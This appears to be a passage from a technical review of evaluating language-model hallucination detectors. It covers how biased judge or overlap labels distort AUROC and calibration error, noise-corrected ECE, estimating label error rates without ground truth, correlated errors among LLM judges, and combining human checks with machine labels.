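Simpler label sources did worse than the good judges. An entailment model with its usual threshold had a kappa of 0.03 to 0.05 and overstated the hallucination rate by 45 to 57 points. ROUGE-L reached a kappa of 0.35 to 0.47, but only after the researchers tuned its threshold on human labels. The best thresholds were around 0.03 to 0.07, far below the customary 0.3 or 0.5, because the answers were much longer than the references. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covered 37 language models, similarly found that many automatic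 measures matched human judgements poorly and that evaluation with GPT-4 worked best overall.

### How far the audit generalises

The human labels follow the factual definition, so a prompt with the same definition was bound to match them better. The audit measures the error caused by a prompt that doesn't suit its purpose, and the size of that error depends on how strict real benchmarks are. Valjakka and colleagues classify GPT-4's check in the study by Farquhar and colleagues as a faithfulness test, but GPT-4 was asked only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. That wording leaves more room for true additions than the faithfulness prompt Valjakka and colleagues used. The judging prompt used by Janiak and colleagues includes an example in which a correct name with extra film details counts as correct.

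The three best judges also disagreed with the human more often on long answers. With the factual prompt, they disagreed on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. Many detector studies ask for brief answers, so their labels should contain fewer errors.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini, used as a judge, agreed with the existing human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers supplied with TruthfulQA, a kappa of 0.91. The errors were again mostly in one direction, with the judge rejecting 8.5% of the correct answers and accepting 0.5% of the wrong ones. In the audit by Valjakka and colleagues, the same judge reached a kappa of only 0.48 to 0.66 on model-written answers to TruthfulQA questions, even with the factual prompt. High agreement on a dataset's own answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can label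 the answers a model writes.

Human labels can also be wrong. The two people in the audit disagreed on 29 of 300 answers, and the main results use only the first person's labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed disputed labels after reading a language model's reasons, and the hallucination rate changed. The reviewers may have noticed real mistakes or merely been persuaded by the model's reasons, so the revised labels aren't necessarily better.

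### Why biased labels put a floor under ECE

If labels overstate the hallucination rate, no detector whose average score matches the true rate can get a low expected calibration error (ECE). Let s_b be the average hallucination score in bin b and r_b the share of its answers labelled as hallucinations. Then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |r_b − s_b| ≥ |Σ (n_b / N) (r_b − s_b)| = |r − s|

where r is the labelled hallucination rate over the whole test and s is the average score. The inequality holds because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall averages but not in ECE. It applies to any choice of bins.

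With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini labelled 67.0% of Llama's answers as hallucinations, while humans labelled 44.7%. A detector perfectly calibrated against the human labels has an average score of 0.447, so its ECE against GPT-5-mini's labels is at least 0.22. This minimum is 0.48 for GPT-5.4's labels of Mistral's answers, but only 0.04 for GPT-5-mini's labels of the TruthfulQA answers in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*.

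Recalibrating a detector on GPT-5-mini's labels would hide the errors in those labels. The detector's average score would rise to about 0.67, and its ECE could fall to near zero on new answers labeled by the same judge, but it would overstate the true hallucination rate by 22 percentage points.

Labels that wrongly reject correct answers make models look overconfident. In the Sem-ECE tests, the agreement among Claude's repeated answers on SimpleQA exceeded its labelled accuracy by 36 points. If the labels had wrongly rejected 22% of all answers, the real gap would be 14 points. SimpleQA's questions have short answers, so an error that large is unlikely there.

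Labels that give the correct overall hallucination rate can still give the wrong ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector gives half the answers a hallucination score of 0.1 and the other half a score of 0.9. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the labelled hallucination rates in the two groups become 18% and 82%. The overall rate is still 50%, equal to the mean score, so the floor on ECE is zero, but the measured ECE is 0.08.

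### Text overlap rewards detectors that measure length

Janiak and colleagues scored six established types of detector against ROUGE-L labels and against GPT-4o-mini's labels. The table shows AUROC for Mistral 7B's answers to Natural Questions, with no example answers in the prompt. It includes answer length as a detector, which treats longer answers as more suspicious.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
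|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank (internal states) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (internal states) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (token probabilities) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores, so a detector that flags long answers agrees with ROUGE-L labels whether or not the answers are true. Repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times, which added no information, raised one AUROC under ROUGE-L labels from 0.852 to 0.964. Semantic entropy ranked fourth of the six established detectors under ROUGE-L and first under the judge, but it still correlated with answer length, at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

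The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 45.9%, is the drop for perplexity in this table divided by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives a drop of 31%.

The choice of labels affects calibration at least as much. Mistral's labelled accuracy on these questions was 7.8% under ROUGE-L and 39.0% under the judge. A detector's average score cannot be close to both, so its ECE must be at least 0.156, half the gap between them, under one of the two label sources. On TriviaQA, where the accuracies were 29.0% and 64.8%, the minimum is 0.179.

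Janiak and colleagues also had three people check 200 answers. These reviewers agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels and 74% of the judge's. According to the paper, the sample consisted of cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, which would exaggerate ROUGE-L's weaknesses. But ROUGE-L and the judge each identified 95.7% of the hallucinations, which is impossible if they disagreed on every answer. The make-up of the sample is therefore unclear, and these percentages can't be assumed to hold for ordinary answers.

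Santilli and colleagues ran a broader comparison of seven ways of labelling answers and eight detection methods, across four models and four datasets. Answer length did well as a detector under word-overlap labels but came last under labels from judging models. They also collected four human judgements for each of 450 answers, and the judging models' labels matched these best. However, they told the human judges to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. Extra details were acceptable unless they introduced a contradiction, so "Paris, founded in 1887" could be marked correct despite the false date. The result therefore supports using judging models to check the main answer, but not every claim in the response.

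### Benchmark artefacts and units of annotation

A correct label can still be predictable from the wording of the answers. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six benchmarks, four of which put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. As a control, they measured the word similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference, using no information from the model under test. This similarity score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

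Their own detector, a classifier on the model's internal states, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.43 and 0.56 on the six benchmarks with Llama 3.3 70B, close to guessing. The comparison included classifiers trained to predict semantic entropy from internal states, but not semantic entropy itself.

The paper describes the other two benchmarks as free of the artefact, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for the text control. But its results table lists an AUROC of 0.77 for the control on one of them, HaluBench. High scores on that benchmark may therefore also be partly due to wording.

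Benchmark design can also determine the hallucination rate. *PARALLAX* used 250 correct and 250 hallucinated answers from HaluEval, so a score calibrated on them would be too high wherever hallucinations are rarer.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, and that scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if the definitions, units and metrics match. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the labels mark characters, words, names or sentences.

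They also studied 154 answers in which several people had marked the hallucinated text. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and compared them with the others' marks. A metric that requires identical boundaries gave a score of 0.288 when the reference was the text most people had marked, and 0.071 when it was all the text anyone had marked. A metric that accepts any prediction inside the reference gave 0.410 with the first reference and 0.750 with the second. That second metric is easy to exploit, because marking a single character in each hallucinated passage earns a perfect score.

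Most detectors that compare repeated answers judge whole answers, so boundaries within an answer matter less to them, but the choice of unit still affects calibration. If every answer in a test has ten sentences and exactly one is false, the hallucination rate is 100% for answers and 10% for sentences, so a probability calibrated for one unit is badly wrong for the other.

### What a shared labelling rule protects

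Automatic labels have practical advantages. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets that include trivia, summaries, mathematics and computer code. GPT-4o-mini labels every response using the references, and the benchmark leaves out refusals. Labelling so many responses by hand would be expensive. Earlier studies had also used such different models, prompts and settings that readers could not compare their results. The benchmark scores every detector against the same labels, including the incorrect ones.

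Santilli and colleagues worked out when this makes the comparison fair. Let A be a detector's true AUROC, p the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and q the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If label errors are unrelated to the detector's score among answers that are truly right, and likewise among those that are truly wrong, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p + q − 1)

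When p and q are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. Both measured AUROCs are too low, but the better detector still ranks first. The defence therefore holds for ranking detectors by AUROC, provided that the label errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores and the test is large enough.

That condition is doubtful for detectors that compare repeated answers. A strict faithfulness judge tends to reject answers with added details. As the Canberra example showed, such answers also tend to fall into separate semantic classes, which raises semantic entropy. The judge's mistakes would then make the detector look better than it is. A judge that uses the same model as the detector could cause a similar problem if both make the same mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues,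 2026) tested several kinds of label noise, each affecting 15% of labels. When a language model had supplied the labels, detectors based on language models looked better than they were, whereas random errors made detectors look worse.

Using the same labeling rule for every detector does not ensure a fair comparison of calibration, even when label errors are completely random. In the earlier example with 10% of labels flipped, the perfectly calibrated detector with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 had a measured ECE of 0.08. A second detector that gave the same answers scores of 0.18 and 0.82 would have a measured ECE of zero, although its probabilities are off by 0.08. The two detectors have the same AUROC, but the flipped labels make the second look better calibrated. Testing on more answers would not help, because the problem is label error rather than sampling error. Evaluators would have to estimate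 the label errors from a set of human-checked answers and correct for them.

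## Judging calibration when no ground truth is available

A company that runs a hallucination detector rarely has correct answers to the questions its users ask. What it can do about this depends on why the answers are missing:

- The truth may be available at a cost. Someone with an afternoon in the town archive could find out when the bridge opened.
- The truth may come later. If a model names the likely cause of a patient's symptoms, a biopsy may settle the matter in two weeks.
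- There may be no agreed truth. Historians who have read the same documents can still disagree about whether a model's account of a war is misleading.

Calibration needs a new definition when there is no agreed correct answer. The usual definition still applies if correct answers exist but are hard to obtain or only become known later, and the difficulty is then collecting enough labels.

### Calibration to expert opinion

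When experts disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination, a detector can still predict the share of qualified experts who would call it one. A score of 0.7 would then mean that 70% of them would do so. Hanada and Futami mention work of this kind but assume that each case has one true label, even if nobody knows it. Under that assumption, disagreement between experts is an error to remove, whereas a detector that predicts opinions should reflect the disagreement in its score.

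An evaluator can check a detector's scores against average expert opinion with only one opinion per answer, provided each expert is picked at random. If 100 answers score 0.7 and the experts reject about 70 of them, the score matches average opinion. But the evaluator can't tell from one opinion per answer how divided the experts are. They might all reject the same 70 answers, or each answer might split them 70 to 30. If the evaluator collected a second opinion on each answer, the two experts would always agree in the first case but agree only 58% of the time in the second.

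A detector calibrated to expert opinion reproduces any mistakes the experts share. Its probabilities also apply only to the kind of expert and the instructions used in the test.

### Why agreement can't validate itself

Even when a true answer exists, samples alone cannot reliably show whether a detector is calibrated. Suppose every text that mentions the bridge copies one newspaper report, which gives 1931 as the opening year. The report may be right, or it may contain a printing error and the bridge opened in 1934. The training text is the same in both cases, so the model, its ten samples and their agreement rate of 0.70 are the same too. A test that uses only the samples must therefore give the same result in both cases, and that result is wrong in one of them.

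The argument also applies to calibration. The same agreement rates could be well calibrated in one world and badly overconfident in the other.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general result for models that give yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer is a hallucination. The verdicts might be unrelated to the truth, so that hallucinations and sound answers get the same pattern of votes. Any hallucination rate from 0% to 100% would then fit the observed votes equally well. Adding models or repeating the prompts doesn't rule this out. Assuming that hallucinations get at least as many flags as sound answers doesn't rule it out either, because that assumption allows equal numbers.

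Chen and colleagues also consider methods that report a range for the true rate. If the range must contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, no matter how the models' errors depend on each other, then it must run from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

Agreement is evidence only if we assume something that links it to the truth. For example, the self-forecast test for base models needs no reference answers, but it relies on a theory about training with log loss.

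### How label errors change the observed rate

Evaluators usually turn to a label source such as a judging model, which makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it flags a share a of sound answers and a share b of hallucinations. Among answers with a true hallucination rate z, it flags

observed rate = a(1 − z) + bz = a + (b − a)z

In the audit by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5-mini with the faithfulness prompt flagged 70 of Llama's 166 sound answers (42%) and 131 of its 134 hallucinations (98%). At those rates, a true hallucination rate of 10% would appear as 0.42 + 0.56 × 0.10, or about 48%, and a true rate of 50% would appear as 70%. On a reliability diagram, a perfectly calibrated detector's points would lie on a line that starts at 42% and ends at 98%.

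Inverting the formula recovers the true rate:

z = (observed rate − a) / (b − a)

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) contains a warning that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gives the necessary adjustment.

The correction divides by 0.56, which makes every sampling error 1.8 times as large. If the judge happens to flag only 35% of a small group, the corrected rate is −12.5%, which is impossible.

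A more serious problem is that a and b can change with the answers being judged. The same judge, with the same prompt, flagged 37% of Gemma's sound answers and 80% of Mistral's. It flagged 89% of all Mistral's answers. Correcting that figure with the values of a and b measured on Llama gives a hallucination rate of about 85%, compared with 51% according to the human labels.

### Noise-corrected ECE

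Hanada and Futami build the inverted formula into the expected calibration error (ECE). Let A be 1 if a label source flags an answer and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected label is

U = (A − a) / (b − a)

Given GPT-5-mini's error rates when it judges Llama's answers, each flag counts as 1.04 and each pass as −0.75. These values aren't meaningful for a single answer, but over many answers they average out to the true hallucination rate. If the judge flags 47.6% of a group of answers, the average is 0.10, an estimated hallucination rate of 10%.

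Noise-corrected ECE (NC-ECE) compares these averages with the detector's hallucination scores:

NC-ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |average U in bin k − average score in bin k|

where n_k is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. In the earlier example of random label errors, a was 0.1 and b was 0.9, and a perfectly calibrated detector had a measured ECE of 0.08. The correction turns the labelled rates of 18% and 82% back into 10% and 90%, so NC-ECE is zero apart from chance variation.

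When labels come from several sources, Hanada and Futami correct each source's labels before averaging them, and give more weight to sources whose corrected labels are less noisy. Taking a majority vote before correcting the labels generally leaves a bias that more answers cannot remove.

### Estimating error rates without checked answers

People could estimate a and b by checking some answers, but Hanada and Futami estimate them from unchecked labels, using two methods developed for medicine. Both methods assume that label sources make mistakes independently. Under this assumption, two sources can agree more often than chance only because both depend on the truth, so the extra agreement can be used to estimate how accurate they are.

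With one source, we can measure only the share of answers it flags, which isn't enough to determine three unknowns (a, b and the hallucination rate). With two sources, we can measure the share each flags and the share both flag, but these three numbers can't determine five unknowns (a and b for each source, and the hallucination rate).

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated error rates without ground truth by applying two tests to two populations with different disease rates. This gives six independent numbers. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two disease rates.

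Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that one test missed 3.4% of cases and the other 3.1%. The miss rates were similar, at 3.0% and 3.3%, among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is much less plausible for two skin tests. With six numbers and six unknowns, the model can fit the data perfectly even when the errors are not independent, so a good fit doesn't support the assumption.

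Hanada and Futami divide answers into the two populations by the detector's own scores, for example those below 0.5 and those above. The detector doesn't have to be calibrated, but the hallucination rate must differ between the populations.

Three sources don't need separate groups, because their labels give seven numbers for seven unknowns. For this case, Hanada and Futami use the model from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which estimates how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true state. The EM algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, uses it to estimate each source's error rates, and then uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

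Every solution has a counterpart in which hallucinations and sound answers are swapped. To rule it out, the evaluator has to make an assumption, such as that a particular source flags hallucinations more often than sound answers.

### The error bound

Hanada and Futami prove that, with 95% probability, NC-ECE differs from the true ECE by at most

L h + B √(2(M ln 2 + ln 40) / n) + d

The first term is the error from binning, where h is the width of the widest bin and L is the limit on how quickly miscalibration changes with the score. The second is the sampling error with n answers and M bins. For a single source, B is 1/(b − a). The last term, d, comes from dividing the errors in the estimates of a and b by the estimated gap between them.

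For a judge with a = 0.42 and b = 0.98, using ten bins, the sampling term is 0.26 with 1,000 answers. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 27,000 answers. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors should be much smaller. But if the estimate of a or b is off by 0.05, d is about 0.09, and evaluating more answers with the same estimates doesn't reduce it.

### Experiments with simulated and human labels

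Hanada and Futami first simulated three label sources that wrongly flagged 8% to 18% of negative cases and missed 6% to 16% of positive ones. With 8,000 cases, half for estimating the error rates and half for measuring calibration, the ECE estimates were off by an average of 0.006 to 0.020, depending on how well calibrated the simulated predictor was. Using all the cases for both purposes reduced the average error to 0.004 to 0.013. A plain majority vote did almost as well in one of the miscalibrated conditions, since independent sources rarely make the same mistake.

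They also recalibrated ordinary classifiers on four real datasets, with simulated errors in the labels. The table gives the ECE against the original labels before and after histogram binning.

| Dataset | Before | Fitted to faulty labels | Fitted to corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| Credit card default | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| Home loans | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
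| Medical spending | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

Recalibrating on faulty labels worsened calibration on three of the four datasets, while correcting the labels first improved it on all four. The correction was less reliable with temperature scaling, which raised the expected calibration error on medical spending to 0.121. The simulated sources also made exactly the kind of errors the theory assumes.

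A harder test used labels that people had given to small photographs, sorted into animals and vehicles. Recalibrating on these uncorrected labels lowered the ECE measured against them from 0.028 to 0.005, but raised the ECE measured against the dataset's reference labels. Correcting the labels before recalibrating raised the first ECE and lowered the second, so an evaluator with only the uncorrected labels would have chosen the version that was worse by the reference labels.

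None of these experiments involved language models, whose mistakes are less likely to fit the assumptions.

### Judges that share the model's misconceptions

NC-ECE assumes that a and b are the same at every score, which is doubtful when the judge is a model with no reference answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* explains that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, which inflates the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge. If a misconception is common, the judge may share it and the answering model may repeat it in every sample. The judge would then miss more hallucinations among unanimous answers than among scattered ones.

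Suppose 15% of unanimous answers are hallucinations. The judge flags 5% of sound answers and 90% of hallucinations overall, but only 50% of the hallucinations that the model repeats in every sample. It therefore flags 11.75% of unanimous answers. Correcting this with the overall rates gives (0.1175 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%, which is further from the true 15% than the uncorrected figure.

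Mistakes that judges share cause a different problem, because methods like Dawid and Skene's treat them as evidence of accuracy. Suppose 30% of answers are hallucinations, and each of three judges flags 80% of hallucinations and 10% of sound answers. Two of the judges always give the same verdict, and the third errs independently. The three-source method produces estimates that fit the data perfectly but are wrong. According to them, the matching judges never make a mistake, and the independent judge misses 36% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 16% of sound answers.

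Real judges are far from independent. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

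When the nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. People also disagreed about many of these pairs, so some of the errors are debatable.

Adding more judges helps little. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 judge configurations for labelling products were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges were wrong on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in a third. According to the paper, the judges don't necessarily share a flaw, because some items may be harder than others. But items that are hard for every judge also violate the independence assumption. Changing the type of judge may not be enough either, since *Decision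 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of judge.

Medical statisticians have models that allow for dependent errors, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that the analyst needs to know which tests are dependent. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) estimates the error that judging models share with the labels meant to check them, but it relies on an assumption it calls untestable. Partly correct answers are also a problem because, according to *AGORA* (2026), Dawid and Skene's model is misspecified when quality varies continuously instead of falling into fixed classes.

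### What contradictions can prove

Disagreement within a panel of judges is a warning sign that needs no reference answers, but *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that it is zero both when all the judges are right and when they are all wrong.

Contradictions give firmer evidence. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and proving this doesn't require knowing which claim is false. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for how often both models accept a false claim.

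The minimum can be far below the actual rate. On three datasets, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the pairs on which two models accepted a common claim involved a shared error, but contradictions proved one in only 2% to 11%. Most of the rest went undetected because a model with a consistent misconception accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its verdicts are as consistent as those of a model that is right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts can't give a higher minimum without further assumptions. They also tried to estimate a maximum with Dawid and Skene's method, but on film reviews the estimate was usually below the actual rate.

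Relying on the detector's own confidence can make calibration worse. *LWCal* (2026) recalibrates classifiers by giving less weight to labels that contradict the classifier's score. If a model repeats a wrong answer in every sample, the detector's confidence will be high, and this method would give less weight to the labels that show the answer is wrong.

### Combining human checks with machine labels

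Checking a random sample of answers by hand avoids the need for independent errors. How many checks this takes depends on the precision required. For an accuracy near p and a margin of error e, at 95% confidence, it takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

If a score group's accuracy is near 80%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 checked answers, and estimating it to within 10 points takes 62. Ten such groups would take about 2,460 at the 5-point margin.

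Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses machine labels to reduce this number. A judging model labels many answers, and people check a random sample from the same group. The estimate is

hallucination rate = machine rate − average of (machine label − human label) over the checked answers

Suppose a judge flags 48% of 10,000 answers as hallucinations. In a separate set of 200 answers from the same group, the judge flags 96 (48%), while people find 20 hallucinations (10%). The judge's rate is 38 percentage points too high on this set, so subtracting 38 points from its rate on the 10,000 answers gives an estimated hallucination rate of 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for any number of answers. It remains unbiased even if the judge shares every misconception of the answering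 model, provided the human labels are right.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone. A refined version therefore weights the machine labels between 0 and 1, depending on how informative they are. The table shows how many answers people would have to check for the 80% group, given unlimited machine labels and GPT-5-mini's error rates on Llama's answers.

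| Judge's prompt | Human labels only | With machine labels | With weighted machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 246 | 355 | 197 |
| Factual correctness | 246 | 157 | 124 |

Weighted machine labels halve the human labeling work with the factual prompt, but unweighted labels increase it by 44% with the faithfulness prompt. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can save more than half the human labels when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

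The guarantee that weighting never does harm applies only to large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than human labels alone when people have checked very few answers, and the paper's software requires at least 15 checked answers.

Another option is to estimate a and b from the checked answers and use the inverted formula, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The inverted formula still works if the hallucination rate changes later, as long as a and b stay the same. Prediction-powered inference does not, because the judge's average excess depends on the hallucination rate. For the faithfulness judge, this excess is 22 points when 45% of answers are hallucinations and 38 points when 10% are.

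For either method, the judge must work under the same conditions on the checked answers as on the rest. Error rates measured for a judge that sees a reference answer, for example, don't apply to one that doesn't. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) removed the reference answer to simulate judging without one, and the judges' error rates were high.

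If only rough limits on the judge's accuracy are known, the results of Chen and colleagues still give a range for the hallucination rate. Suppose a judge flags 20% of the answers in a score group, and checks show that it catches at least 80% of the group's hallucinations and passes at least 90% of its sound answers. The true hallucination rate is then between (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 11%, and 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. If the judge may catch only half the hallucinations because of shared misconceptions, the upper limit rises to 40%. With several judges, recording each judge's verdict instead of only the number of flags can narrow the range. In an example with three models that labelled toxic text, this roughly halved its width.

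### A procedure for each case

When the truth is available at a cost:

1. Define what counts as a hallucination and choose the score groups before looking at any labels.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, beginning with the unanimous answers, where repeated errors are hardest to detect.
3. Have people check these answers against outside sources without seeing the detector's scores.
4. If the judging model does well on the checked answers, add its labels for other answers by weighted prediction-powered inference.
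5. Report the accuracy of each group with its margin of error, and draw a new sample when the model, the prompt or the type of question changes.

If the correct answers will be known later, the evaluator can check calibration once enough of them arrive. To prepare, the evaluator should store each answer with its score, the date and the model version, and decide in advance what evidence will show whether it was right. The cases that get checked may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 diagnoses each have a hallucination score of 0.2, and 200 of them are wrong, as a calibrated detector would predict. If doctors order biopsies for 150 of the wrong diagnoses, because they look doubtful, and for 150 of the 800 right ones, half the checked cases will be wrong and the detector will seem to badly underestimate the error rate. Checking a random sample of cases avoids this problem. If the procedure is too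 risky or expensive to order at random, the evaluator can estimate how likely each type of case was to be checked and give more weight to results from the less likely types.

When there is no agreed truth, the evaluator should first separate the claims that can be checked, such as dates and quotations, and treat those as above. For the rest, the evaluator chooses a group of experts, gives them written instructions, and asks one randomly chosen expert whether to reject each sampled answer, with a second expert also judging some of them. The evaluator should then describe the score to users as the expected share of experts who would reject the answer. If no suitable experts are available, it is safer to tell users only how many answers agreed, for example seven of ten, without converting this to a probability.
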